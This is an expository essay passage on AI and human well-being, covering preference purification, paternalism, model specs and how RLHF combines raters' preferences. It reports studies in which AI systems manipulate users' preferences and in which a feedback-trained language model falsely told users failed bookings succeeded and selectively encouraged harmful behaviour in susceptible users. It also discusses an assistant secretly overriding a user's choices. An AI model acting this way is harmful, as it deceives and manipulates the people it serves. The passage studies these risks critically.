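Economists faced the same problem when experiments showed that people's choices depend on seemingly irrelevant details. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) describe a study in which workers chose a free snack to be delivered a week later. For the same delivery time, they were more likely to pick something unhealthy if they chose in the late afternoon, when most were probably hungrier, than if they chose after lunch. In another experiment, students who had just been given a coffee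 mug typically wanted $7.12 to sell it, while students choosing between a mug and money typically valued the mug at $3.12.

If choices are this unstable, satisfying people's preferences seems a poor measure of their welfare. Many behavioural economists keep the measure but correct the preferences first. They treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to work out what the person would have chosen without those mistakes. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls this "preference purification".

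Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a cautious method that separates the options from the circumstances of the choice, such as the time of day, and relies only on preferences that do not depend on those circumstances. If one student gave both of the typical answers about the mug, she would prefer it to $3 and prefer $8 to it, whether she was choosing or selling. The method can't rank the mug against $5, because she would take the money if offered a choice between them but would not sell the mug for $5 once she had it.

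The method also can't determine whether apples or crisps are better for a man who chooses apples in the morning and crisps at night. An economist can leave the question open, but the shopping assistant has to order something. It could ignore his choices at night on the grounds that hunger distorts them, but hunger may instead remind him how much he enjoys crisps. His choices cannot show which explanation is right.

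Other economists go further and ask what people would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and perfect self-control. Infante and colleagues object that this treats a person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. The shell accounts for moods and biases, but nobody explains how the inner agent thinks or why it would have a settled preference about crisps. The mug experiment suggests that something is wrong with the students' valuations, but it doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low.

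They accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. If two suppliers sell the same electricity and a customer picks the more expensive tariff, it is reasonable to assume she would rather pay less. An economist can rank tariffs by price without knowing anything about her mind, but no similar ranking exists for an apple and a chocolate bar.

Hausman replied that purification does not need an inner agent. He described a woman who cares about her health and knows that sugar binges are bad for her, but sometimes binges and regrets it straight afterwards. He argued that we can tell from her other attitudes alone that she would prefer fruit to cake if she were rational. In *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden acknowledged that Hausman does not fully endorse the approach they had criticised, but still held that his example makes sense only if one assumes an inner rational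 agent.

*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification by distinguishing two meanings of rationality. Procedural rationality concerns how a person forms her attitudes, and a procedurally rational preference needs some inner process to produce it. Structural rationality concerns only whether her attitudes fit together. In the structural sense, her purified preferences are the ones she would have if they all fitted together, and no hidden agent has to produce them.

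This seems a good answer to the charge that purification relies on imaginary psychology. But there is usually more than one way to make someone's attitudes consistent. Hausman's woman could stop bingeing, or she could care less about her health and stop regretting the binges. His example is convincing because her concern, her knowledge and her regret all favour stopping. When a person's attitudes are more evenly divided, whoever purifies them has to decide which ones to keep.

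### Systems that change the person they serve

The arguments so far assume that a person's wants stay fixed while someone else tries to discover them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, consider wants that change, partly because the system influences them. In their example, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse if she ever asks for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. If its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, it may have learned that soothing her worries about health works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice then eats badly and is truly satisfied, although her earlier self might have been horrified.

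The standard mathematical model of a decision-making system includes a set of situations, a set of actions, rules for how actions change the situation, and a single reward function. Carroll and colleagues replace the single function with a family of them, written *R*_θ, where θ stands for everything about the person that affects how she judges an outcome, including her beliefs and emotions. An action can change θ as well as the situation.

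In a simple case, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a believer, and doing nothing turns him back. Bob scores each showing −100 when he isn't a believer and +100 when he is. Doing nothing always scores 0, and the system runs for ten evenings.

| Policy | Judged by Bob's initial preferences | Judged by his preferences each evening | Judged by his final preferences |
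|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Show conspiracy theories every evening | −1,000 | 800 | 1,000 |

The 800 is the sum of one evening at −100 and nine at +100. Bob's earlier self endorses doing nothing, and his later self endorses the conspiracy theories. Both preferences are real and the system can predict them perfectly, so better data would not settle which one it should follow.

A system that judges each moment by the person's preferences at that moment can gain by making people easier to please. Feeds that learn from clicks as they happen use roughly this standard, which seems natural because the person is the one living through the moment. In Bob's case, converting him leaves the system better off from the third evening. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two possible reward functions and a change that cannot be undone. If the best long-run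 average under the old preferences is lower than what the system could achieve under the new ones, a system that plans far enough ahead will change the person's preferences.

Judging outcomes by a person's final preferences gives the system even more reason to influence him, because his initial objections no longer count. One might still prefer final preferences because people often judge better in hindsight. But under this standard, converting Bob becomes worthwhile after a single evening. Carroll and colleagues compare the use of final preferences with RLHF, in which raters judge an answer after reading it and may already have been swayed by its flattery or confident tone.

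Optimising for Bob's initial preferences protects him, but only because he starts out disliking conspiracy theories. If he had started as a believer, the system would keep him one, and would convert him back if he ever changed his mind. A therapy chatbot that served a patient's initial preferences might encourage the unhealthy thoughts he came in with. Even optimising for initial preferences can lead a system to change someone. In a case adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that optimised for this initial ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he became.

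The scores alone cannot show whether a change is good. Suppose the ten evenings were piano lessons that a boy hated at first and later loved. The table would be identical, but many parents would choose the lessons. To treat the two cases differently, a designer needs a view, drawn from something other than the scores, about which changes in a person are legitimate.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, and each either rewards some undesirable influence or is too cautious. A system that looks only one step ahead would have no reason to convert Bob, since he dislikes the first evening. But it would still show people clickbait, which is rewarded immediately and loses their trust later. A system could also judge its actions by the preferences people would have developed without it. This allows for natural growth, but the system would not try to help anyone improve beyond that, and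 somebody would have to estimate what Bob would have become if he had never opened the app.

The most cautious proposal allows a policy only if every self the person could become would consider it at least as good as doing nothing. This guarantees that no version of Bob is worse off by his own standards, but it also rules out the piano lessons, because the boy at the start objects. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose wants are changing without a complete theory. That is encouraging for an assistant with a few familiar tasks, but less so for a system that searches thousands of possible ways to change someone and picks the one with the highest score, which friends don't usually do.

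Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, propose making a person's long-term control over her life a separate goal, so that the system does not trade it for satisfaction. In their simulations, an AI changed people's goals drastically even when its influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences. The simulated people were simple learning programs, so the result shows that such drift is possible, not that it is likely. Under the proposal, the system would have a reason not to convert Alice if doing so narrowed her future options. But Mitelut and colleagues expect AI systems to increasingly judge what reduces a person's agency, so those systems would have to measure agency, which is another disputed concept.

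### Training on the feedback of susceptible users

Researchers have also tested experimentally whether training on people's reactions can produce manipulation. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained language model from Meta. They trained it repeatedly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. The conversations covered personal problems, travel bookings, politics and advice about risky choices.

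When all the simulated users rewarded bad behaviour, the model learned it within a few rounds. It encouraged harmful habits when users wanted approval for them. When a booking failed, the model told users it had gone through, or tried to talk them out of the trip. Larger models from Google also became more harmful after the same kind of training.

The researchers then made only 2 per cent of the users in the personal-problem conversations susceptible, meaning that they rated harmful encouragement highly. These users' descriptions suggested that they were gullible or depended heavily on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving everyone else suitable advice. It still learned to do this when the descriptions did not mention gullibility, so it could use other differences to tell the users apart.

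This is personalisation working as designed, since ratings were highest when the model gave each group what it rewarded. If a thumbs-up counts as a revealed preference, the susceptible users were getting what they wanted. When 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the model's scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity were also no different from before training.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Adding safety examples, even up to three-quarters of the training data, did little to reduce the harm but improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the data worked better in some settings. With the travel bookings, this filtering stopped the false confirmations, but the model learned to steer users away from booking instead, which was harder to detect.

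When the researchers had the trained model write out its reasoning before answering, the model almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user's well-being. The researchers warn that this written reasoning may not reflect how the model produces its answers. Even so, auditors who read a system's stated reasons should not take an appeal to well-being as evidence that the advice is good.

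The researchers designed the susceptible users to reward harmful answers, and they chose the 2 per cent figure without estimating how many real people would do so. They did not test real users, partly for ethical reasons, but argue that the danger exists as long as a small minority gives such feedback. Evidence from 2025 makes that assumption more plausible. Real users' ratings helped to train the flattering version of GPT-4o, and users at first rated the potentially distorting conversations in Anthropic's analysis positively. Neither case shows a model singling out susceptible people. To look for that, a company would have to compare how its model treats different kinds of users.

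## When a system may act for a person's own good

Suppose a shopping assistant works out that a man who eats crisps every night wants to stop. When he next orders some, it could remind him that he wants to stop, move the crisps to the bottom of the list, or leave them out of the delivery without telling him. Even if the assistant is right about what he wants, someone still has to decide which of these it may do.

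### What makes an act paternalistic

The American philosopher Gerald Dworkin calls an act paternalistic if it interferes with a person's liberty or autonomy, if the person has not consented to it, and if whoever does it acts because they expect it to do that person good. Secretly leaving out the crisps meets all three conditions. It would not be paternalistic if the man had told the assistant last week to refuse him, or if the assistant did it only to save his wife money. A reminder hardly interferes with him. Moving the crisps down the list is harder to classify. He can still order them, so he keeps his liberty, but if the trick works only because he doesn't notice it, it bypasses his judgement.

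Soft paternalism allows interference only when a choice is uninformed or not fully voluntary. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill imagines a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, a bystander may pull him back, because he does not want to fall into the river. Hard paternalism would also allow the bystander to stop a man who knows the bridge is unsafe and wants to cross it anyway.

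Paternalism can also concern a person's means or her ends. Requiring a cyclist to wear a helmet is paternalism about means if she cares most about arriving alive but underestimates the danger. If she knows the danger and cares more about feeling the wind in her hair, the same requirement is paternalism about ends, because it replaces her priorities with someone else's.

### Mill's objections

Mill accepted the rescue at the bridge but rejected hard paternalism towards adults. He wrote that a person's own good "is not a sufficient warrant" for exercising power over him. He argued that people know their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else, so outsiders who interfere will probably judge wrongly. He also thought that people develop judgement only by using it, and that a society learns which lives are good by letting people try different ones.

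Better data weakens only one of these objections. The argument from knowledge is weaker than it was in 1859, because a chatbot with years of someone's messages may remember things about her that she has forgotten. But people get no more practice at choosing when a system steers them well than when it steers them badly. The argument about variety has become stronger, because one company can now push hundreds of millions of people towards the same idea of a good life.

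Mill did not extend his principle to children, or to whole peoples he considered backward. The second exception shows how easily even a defender of liberty can decide that others are not ready for it.

### An argument for steering people

A defender of a paternalist optimising system could argue as follows:

1. People often fail by their own standards.
2. The system can tell when they are failing.
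3. Its steering makes their lives go better.
4. The improvement is worth more than the self-direction they lose.

If all four premises are true in a given case, the system may steer the person. But someone who is 80 per cent sure of each premise, and treats them as independent, should be only about 41 per cent sure that all four are true.

### Failing by one's own standards

Smokers pay for courses to help them stop, and employees who mean to save for retirement put it off for years. In *Nudge* (2008), the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein propose arranging choices so that people end up better off "as judged by themselves", without removing any options. In a savings scheme that Thaler designed with Shlomo Benartzi, employees agree to put part of their future pay rises into a pension and can leave the scheme whenever they like.

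The test is meant to allow paternalism about means but not about ends. However, it leaves open when people should judge. A woman may be grateful for the scheme at 65 but have resented it at 30, when she couldn't afford a holiday. Later approval is also weak evidence if the steering changed what the person wants, as it did with Bob and the conspiracy theories.

The economist Robert Sugden doubts that people have hidden "true" preferences. He also doubts that they see themselves as failing as often as paternalists assume. A man who says he ought to lose weight and then orders cake may have two wishes and act on one of them. He may not think he has a problem, let alone want help. Sugden would rather widen people's opportunities and treat them as responsible for their choices.

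People do fail to meet their own standards, but counting their unhealthy choices will exaggerate how often they do. Better evidence is that someone has already tried to restrain themselves, for instance by installing software that blocks gambling sites.

### Telling a lapse from a choice

The economists Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman argue in *Escaping Paternalism* (2020) that planners lack the knowledge to correct people's mistakes. A planner would have to know what a person really prefers, how strong each of her biases is, what she already does to control them, and how they affect one another. Suppose a woman overestimates the risks of smoking but is weak-willed. These biases partly cancel out, so correcting her beliefs alone could lead her to smoke more.

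Rizzo and Whitman wrote mainly about governments, which have to set one rule for millions of people. A chatbot can adapt to one person and ask her what she is trying to do, which answers part of the objection. But if lapses are rare, many of even an accurate system's interventions will be wrong. Suppose people will regret 100 of 1,000 late-night orders, and a system correctly classifies 90 per cent of the regretted orders and 90 per cent of the rest. It flags 90 of the regretted orders, but also 90 of the other 900, so half of its interventions are wrong. If people regretted 500, only a tenth would be wrong.

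The acceptable error rate depends on what the system does next. A needless reminder wastes a few seconds, whereas wrongly withholding food treats a competent adult as incompetent. An accuracy of 90 per cent could therefore be enough to justify a reminder but not a secret refusal.

### Whether following advice makes people better off

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) tested what happens after people take a chatbot's advice. Most of the team work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. They recruited a representative sample of 2,302 people in Britain and randomly assigned them to nine groups. Each person talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. People in eight groups discussed their health, career or relationships, while those in the ninth talked about hobbies. Across the first eight groups, the researchers varied whether the chatbot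 had extra safety instructions, gave concrete suggestions, or had personal information about the user.

Two to three weeks later, 75.6 per cent of those who had discussed a personal matter said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5 per cent of the hobby group. Personal information slightly raised the share who said they had followed the advice, from 73.6 to 77.7 per cent. People were not noticeably more careful when more was at stake. More than 60 per cent followed advice even when a language model had rated its potential consequences as high.

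Following the advice gave them no advantage in well-being. People who had discussed personal matters scored slightly lower than the hobby group (by 0.09) on a combined measure from ten questionnaires straight after the conversation. By the follow-up the difference was 0.02 and could easily have been zero. Those whose chatbot had personal information scored a little higher than those whose chatbot had none, but no higher than the hobby group.

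The results also show a weakness in asking people whether steering has helped them. Those who followed the chatbot's advice said it had made them feel better, rating it about a point higher on a five-point scale than those who ignored it. People who followed advice about their hobbies said the same. Followers in both groups also gained more in well-being than non-followers, possibly because people ready to change their lives are more likely both to take advice and to improve.

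Everyone in the trial talked to a chatbot, so it could not compare advice with no conversation, and it relied on people's own reports of whether they had followed the advice. It covered one conversation with one model, in a general population rather than among people in crisis, and an extra filter removed potentially harmful replies. The model had not been trained to improve users' well-being over several weeks. A system built for that might do better, but its builders would have to show it, because the trial found that a chatbot can strongly influence what people do without a lasting benefit.

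Studies of food point the same way. *When LLMs Can't Help* (2025) describes a seven-week randomised trial of a nutrition chatbot, whose language-model features had little or no effect on diet or mood. In *Relational Appliances* (2026), a robot in a refrigerator recommended snacks to 13 people, who took its suggestion 54.9 per cent of the time, against 21.3 per cent expected by chance. Those who cared less about eating healthily complied more. The study had only 21 participants, including the control group, so this pattern could be a fluke. If it is real, the robot most influenced the people who least shared its goal, which is closer to paternalism about ends than about means.

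### What self-direction is worth

In *Against Autonomy* (2013), the philosopher Sarah Conly goes further than Thaler and Sunstein, arguing that governments should sometimes force people to do what serves their own long-term aims, for example by banning cigarettes. She argues that nudges still leave people free to ruin their health, and that we defer to individual choice because we overestimate how well people reason. Governments already restrict choice in this way by requiring prescriptions for dangerous medicines, and few people object.

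Conly would permit coercion only if the activity really conflicts with people's long-term aims, the measure works, its benefits exceed its costs, and no other measure would work more efficiently. By her standard, the evidence on chatbots does not yet justify coercion. Voters can argue about a cigarette ban and repeal it because it is public and the same for everybody, but they have much less to argue about when a chatbot steers each user differently in private.

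How much people lose depends on why self-direction matters. If it is one part of well-being, a system could include it in its score and trade a small loss of self-direction for a large gain in health. But the system would have to add up the losses over a whole life. The man loses very little self-direction when he is denied one bag of crisps. If the system also chooses his meals, his friends and his job, each choice may look like an improvement, yet he could end up with little say in how he lives.

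Some philosophers hold instead that certain goods benefit a person only if she endorses them, so forced prayer, for example, does nothing for her. Others treat self-direction as a right that no benefit to her can outweigh. On that view, steering a competent adult against her informed choice is wrong even if it benefits her, and the fourth premise fails.

Together, these objections allow reminders and requested help, because these reduce people's self-direction only a little and mistakes are easy to reverse. They count heavily against secret or forceful steering by systems whose benefits nobody has demonstrated.

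### An opt-in well-being mode

Anderson and colleagues try to keep the benefits of guidance without paternalism. They want providers to leave the ordinary chatbot as it is and add a mode for people who want help with their lives. The mode's designers would have to make three choices that developers already make by default when they train current systems.

| Choice | Ordinary chatbot | Well-being mode |
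|---|---|---|
| When to judge success | As soon as the user has read the answer | Days or weeks later, by regret, clarity and progress towards goals |
| Whose interests count | The current user's satisfaction | Also limits on harm to others, damage to shared facts and unequal treatment of groups |
| How the model behaves | It complies unless a safety rule prevents it | The user picks a role, and the model may disagree if it gives reasons |

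As a concierge, the model carries out the user's request; as a collaborator, it works through the request with her; and as a coach, it challenges her when it matters. She can overrule the model or change its role at any time.

Anderson and colleagues give the example of someone who keeps asking for reassurance about ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" may be a fine answer once, but weeks of such answers can keep her from facing the truth. Developers could cheaply train a model to avoid this pattern by rewarding single replies that help her live with uncertainty. They could also train a second model to predict how a conversation will turn out. The most expensive method is to compare whole conversations using what people say about them later.

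Each choice in the table still contains a value judgement. A coach could meet a target of low regret by lowering people's ambitions. Looking after other people's interests is not paternalism, and Mill would allow interference to prevent harm to others, but a coach that does this makes it less clear what the user has signed up for. If the coach tells her to apologise to her sister, she should be able to find out whether the advice is for her own benefit or her sister's.

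Anderson and colleagues compare their mode to parents who refuse their children sweets, and to therapists and mentors. The therapist is the better model because an adult client chooses her therapist and can leave, whereas a parent may overrule a small child without permission.

### How far consent reaches

Consent can make an interference non-paternalistic by Dworkin's definition, but only if the consent covers that interference. When Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast, he told them to ignore his orders until the ship had passed the Sirens. He knew what he would ask for, why they should refuse, and roughly when they would untie him. A user who turns on a well-being mode knows much less. She may turn it on to get help with her drinking and find a year later that the system is also discouraging her from leaving a secure job.

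She may also have changed in the meantime, partly because of the system. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a language model about relationships on five consecutive days. How close people felt to the model, and how competent and useful they found it, depended more on repeated use than on whether it had personal information about them. Seeking its advice could also affect their stated willingness to ask other people. The study lasted only five days, but someone renewing her consent after a year may already rely on the system she is supposed to be assessing.

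Letting her cancel at any moment protects her from this, but it also defeats one purpose of the mode, because the coach cannot help her resist an urge at midnight if she can switch it off then. Delaying the cancellation by a day would be a compromise, provided she had agreed to the delay and it never applied in an emergency. Consent to help with drinking should not count as consent to career advice, and a major update to the model is a good reason to ask for her consent again.

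Most people never change their settings, so whoever picks the default decides how the system treats them. Thaler and Sunstein point out that a cafeteria has to put some food first, and a chatbot likewise has to start with some style of advice. A company can ask new users to choose the chatbot's role, but it still decides which roles exist and how to describe them. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that defaults, labels and design can steer people even when a mode is optional, and they want outsiders to be able to audit these choices. An optional mode may also fail to reach the people who most need it, since someone who enjoys constant flattery has little reason to look for a coach.

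### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

*Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic uses to train its models, lists a user's autonomy and her well-being as separate things for Claude to consider. In the version online in June 2026, the user has a right to make decisions "within their own life and purview". If she wants a software bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can say so but should then try to fix it her way. Claude should also give weight to her long-term flourishing, not just her immediate interests.

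Anthropic does not want Claude to flatter people or encourage them to rely on it when this is bad for them. It accepts reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, but someone who has said she wants to improve her coding should get a different kind of help. Anthropic calls paternalism and moralising disrespectful, and asks Claude to draw on humanity's wisdom about what makes someone a good presence in another person's life.

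OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. The October 2025 version aimed to "maximize users' autonomy" and their ability to customise the product, as far as was safe and feasible. An earlier OpenAI announcement combined a rule against "steering users with an agenda" with a willingness to give critical feedback. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents these values as a guide for situations that a model's instructions do not cover.

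According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. This could justify more guidance than the earlier aim of maximising autonomy did. For example, if a student asks for a finished essay, a model that writes it gives her more freedom, but teaching her to write it may give her more agency. The new wording may change little, however. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, and complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so give little help with hard cases.

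One example suggests how a model can use what it knows about a user without deciding for her. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that a model comparing job offers may consider that the user once said she wanted predictable hours, as long as it tells her it is doing so and lets her correct it. A model may also argue from a particular viewpoint if the user asks it to, but should not do so because it guesses that she wants to hear that viewpoint.

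Both companies therefore prefer informing and challenging people to overruling them, and both admit that their models do not always behave as described. Anthropic relies more openly on what a person would endorse after reflection, which nobody can observe directly. OpenAI has used a standard further from the user's own judgement. In its August 2025 statement about ChatGPT's goals, OpenAI promised "guiding—not deciding" in personal matters, but it also gave itself one test: "if someone we love turned to ChatGPT for support, would we feel reassured?" A mother might be very reassured by a chatbot that talked her daughter out of moving abroad, but under Thaler and Sunstein's standard, "as judged by themselves", it is the daughter's judgement that counts.

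### Deferring to users is also a value judgement

A company could try to avoid deciding what is good for users by having its chatbot do whatever they ask, within the law. That policy also needs a justification. The company might appeal to any of three disputed claims: that users know best what is good for them, that choosing for oneself is part of a good life, or that adults have a right to make their own mistakes.

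An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, makes a similar criticism of Anthropic's constitution. It describes the emphasis on privacy, self-determination and individual well-being as characteristic of rich Western democracies, and says the constitution treats the autonomous individual as the basic unit of moral concern. Suppose a young woman whose family makes marriage decisions together, parents and children alike, asks a chatbot about a proposal. If the chatbot replies that only her own wishes matter, it favours an individualist view of marriage over her family's.

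Deference still has an advantage as a default, because users can ask for something else. A user who wants to follow her parents, her priest or a strict coach can tell a deferential chatbot so, and it can help her do that. Someone who does not know that a system is steering her cannot ask it to stop. The advantage is greatest for people who know they can ask, and it counts only if being able to choose one's guide matters.

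## Value pluralism and combining many people's values

A chatbot can coach one user strictly and defer to the next, so people with different ideas of a good life can each get the help they want. But a city that can afford only one of three programmes has to choose for everybody. A developer who trains a chatbot on thousands of people's ratings is in a similar position, because the ratings conflict and training produces one model.

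### Pluralism, disagreement and relativism

The British philosopher Isaiah Berlin held that there are several basic values, such as liberty, equality and mercy, and that nobody can reduce them to one. They sometimes conflict, and a person who gives up one for another loses something even if she chooses well. This view, called value pluralism, could be true even if everyone agreed about everything. It implies that a single score for even one person's life leaves something out, because her liberty and her health are not amounts of the same thing.

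In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls argued that sincere, sensible people who think freely will go on disagreeing about what makes a life good, because the evidence is complicated and their experience has taught them to weigh it differently. On his view, one of them may still be right, so a single score for well-being could be correct. But a government would still need to justify imposing that score in a way that citizens with other beliefs could accept.

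Relativism is the view that what is good depends on the standards of a culture or a person, and that nothing makes one set of standards correct for everyone. A score could then be right for a Baptist congregation and wrong for the atheists next door, with no neutral way to settle the dispute. Relativism doesn't give a reason for tolerance, though people sometimes offer it as one, because a culture that values converting its neighbours by force would be right to do so by its own standards.

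People can accept one of these claims and reject the others. A hedonist can agree with Rawls about disagreement while believing that pleasure is the only basic value, and Berlin denied that his pluralism made him a relativist. LaCroix and Luccioni (2025), in *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics*, argue that no benchmark can measure whether an AI system is ethical. They want researchers to talk instead about values, which they call "unambiguously relative", so that everyone has to state whose values they mean. That is good advice even if values are not relative, because it requires only that people hold different values. Slave owners and abolitionists held different values, and few people now think that both were right.

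### Options that one scale cannot rank

The woman who has to choose between a job abroad and staying near her sick father may think that neither option is better. If they were exactly equal, an extra £500 a year would make the job the better choice. If she still thinks neither is better with the extra money, the options were not equal. The philosopher Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), called such options incommensurable. He thought that a person's reasons do not settle the choice between them, and she may choose either.

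Ruth Chang, another philosopher, thinks that such options are still comparable. She describes them as "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. In one of her arguments, she compares Mozart with a terrible sculptor. Mozart is clearly more creative, so the two are comparable. If the sculptor improved in tiny steps until he was as good as Michelangelo, neither artist would seem better, and they wouldn't seem equal either. Yet it is hard to believe that one tiny step could make them impossible to compare. Chang also thinks that someone who faces options on a par can commit herself to one and so give herself a reason to choose it. A system that chose for the woman would take that opportunity away.

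A system that gives each option a single number can't represent either view, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger. It could instead give each option a range. If the job is worth 60 to 80 points and staying is worth 55 to 85, the ranges overlap, and they still overlap if the £500 moves the job to 61 to 81. The system could then leave the choice to her whenever two ranges overlap.

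The usual reply is that acting requires some trade-off. A health service that pays £30,000 for a QALY but refuses to pay £40,000 has put a price on health, even if its managers believe that health and money are incommensurable. Refusing to fix a rate of exchange can also leave someone worse off. Suppose the woman gives up the job with the extra £500 to stay, and later gives up staying for the same job without the £500. Each exchange seemed acceptable, but together they lose her £500.

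This shows that a system making many decisions needs to be consistent and probably needs an exchange rate between values, but not that any one rate is correct or that the resulting choice is better. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) propose tests of how well a model can trade one objective for another. They acknowledge that such tests, like most of machine learning, are incompatible with the view that values are incommensurable.

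### Harsanyi, Arrow and Sen

Even if each person's good fits on one scale, someone has to combine the scales. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi argued for adding them up. Suppose each person ranks risky options by expected utility, calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. Suppose also that society's ranking works the same way and matches its members' rankings whenever they all agree. Harsanyi proved that society must then rank options by a weighted sum of its members' utilities, much like the formula in the first section.

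Critics of Harsanyi's theorem most often reject its assumption that society should rank risky options by expected utility. The economist Peter Diamond gave the standard reason in 1967. In a version of his example, a hospital has one dose of a drug and two patients who would benefit equally. If both patients' utilities have equal weight, giving the dose to either one produces the same expected total as tossing a coin. Many people think the coin toss is better because it gives both patients a chance, but a society that prefers it for that reason violates Harsanyi's assumption. The theorem also doesn't specify the weights, so somebody still has to decide how a gain to one person compares with a gain to another.

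Kenneth Arrow, also an economist, asked what is possible using only people's rankings, without comparing how strongly they feel. Majority voting can go in circles. Suppose three residents rank the city's programmes as follows:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Jobs | Clinics | Groups |
| Ben | Clinics | Groups | Jobs |
| Cara | Groups | Jobs | Clinics |

Two of the three prefer jobs to clinics, two prefer clinics to groups, and two prefer groups to jobs, so majority voting gives no consistent ranking. Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of rankings into a consistent ranking for society while also meeting three conditions: society must prefer one option to another if everyone does, no single person may dictate the result, and society's ranking of two options must depend only on how people rank those two.

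People most often reject this last condition, known as the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Someone who ranks five programmes between jobs and clinics probably cares more about the difference than someone who ranks the two next to each other, so the rest of the list may be relevant. Another option is to measure how strongly people feel and compare those strengths across people, which brings back the problem of Harsanyi's weights.

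In 1970 Amartya Sen showed that following unanimous preferences can conflict with letting people decide private matters for themselves. In his example, there are two men and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the other man enjoy it. The other man's first choice is for the prude to have to read it, his second is to read it himself, and his last is for nobody to read it.

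Suppose that a prude, a second man or nobody will read a certain book. If each man may decide whether he reads it, then it is better for the second man to read it than for nobody to, because he wants to read it, and better for nobody to read it than for the prude to, because the prude doesn't want to. But both men would rather the prude read it than the second man. Every outcome is therefore worse than some other outcome.

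Like Sen himself, people most often give up the assumption that society must follow every unanimous preference. Here the men's agreement depends on what each wants the other to read. Nozick preferred to treat rights as limits on what society may decide, which removes private choices from the ranking. An optimising system has the same problem if it counts every preference. If enough neighbours want a woman to dress modestly, their wishes could outweigh hers, unless the designers exclude preferences about other people's private lives.

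### How a reward model combines its raters

Developers who train a chatbot by RLHF also combine preferences, often without choosing a rule for combining them. The reward model gives each answer a score *u*, and the usual formula sets the probability that a rater prefers answer *a* to answer *b* at e^*u*(*a*) / (e^*u*(*a*) + e^*u*(*b*)). Developers fit the scores to many raters' comparisons at once, and the model's input doesn't identify the rater.

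Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) that the fitted scores rank answers in the same order as the Borda count, a voting rule that gives points for each place in a voter's ranking. With three options, a first place is worth 2 points, a second place 1 and a last place 0.

Suppose 100 raters compare three replies to someone who is grieving. Reply A does not mention religion, B mentions faith briefly, and C is a long sermon. 55 raters rank them A, B, C, and the other 45 rank them B, C, A.

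| Reply | Points from the 55 | Points from the 45 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (no religion) | 110 | 0 | 110 |
| B (brief mention of faith) | 55 | 90 | 145 |
| C (long sermon) | 0 | 45 | 45 |

If A wins 55 per cent of its comparisons with B and 55 per cent with C, while B wins all of its comparisons with C, the Borda count picks B even though a majority prefers A to each of the others. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) discusses this known weakness of the Borda count, which can pass over an option that beats every other option head-to-head. The reward model also picks B because it averages the win rates. B averages 72.5 per cent (45 against A and 100 against C), while A averages 55 per cent.

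If the developer leaves out C, the sermon, A wins by 55 to 45, even though C was nobody's first choice and nobody has changed their mind about the other two replies. The choice of replies to compare therefore affects whose values prevail, which Arrow's independence condition was meant to rule out.

A developer might reasonably choose B deliberately as a compromise, since nobody ranks it last and 45 people rank A last. But then the choice should not depend on whether someone happened to include a sermon.

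The Borda count also rewards dishonesty. If 36 of the 55 raters who like A best pretended to prefer the sermon to B, B would drop to 109 points and A would win with 110.

The proof simplifies real training by assuming unlimited data, raters who compare every pair equally often, and a reward model that can give any answer any score. Also, an election has a fixed list of candidates, while a chatbot can write a practically endless number of answers, which change as training goes on. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Yang, 2025) uses the ratio of the best average satisfaction possible for a group of users to the average that a training method achieves for them. For RLHF, the worst-case ratio can be unlimited, depending on how developers pick the pairs. Nash learning from human feedback, another training method, keeps the worst-case ratio as low as any method can guarantee. These worst-case results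 do not show how far real chatbots fall short.

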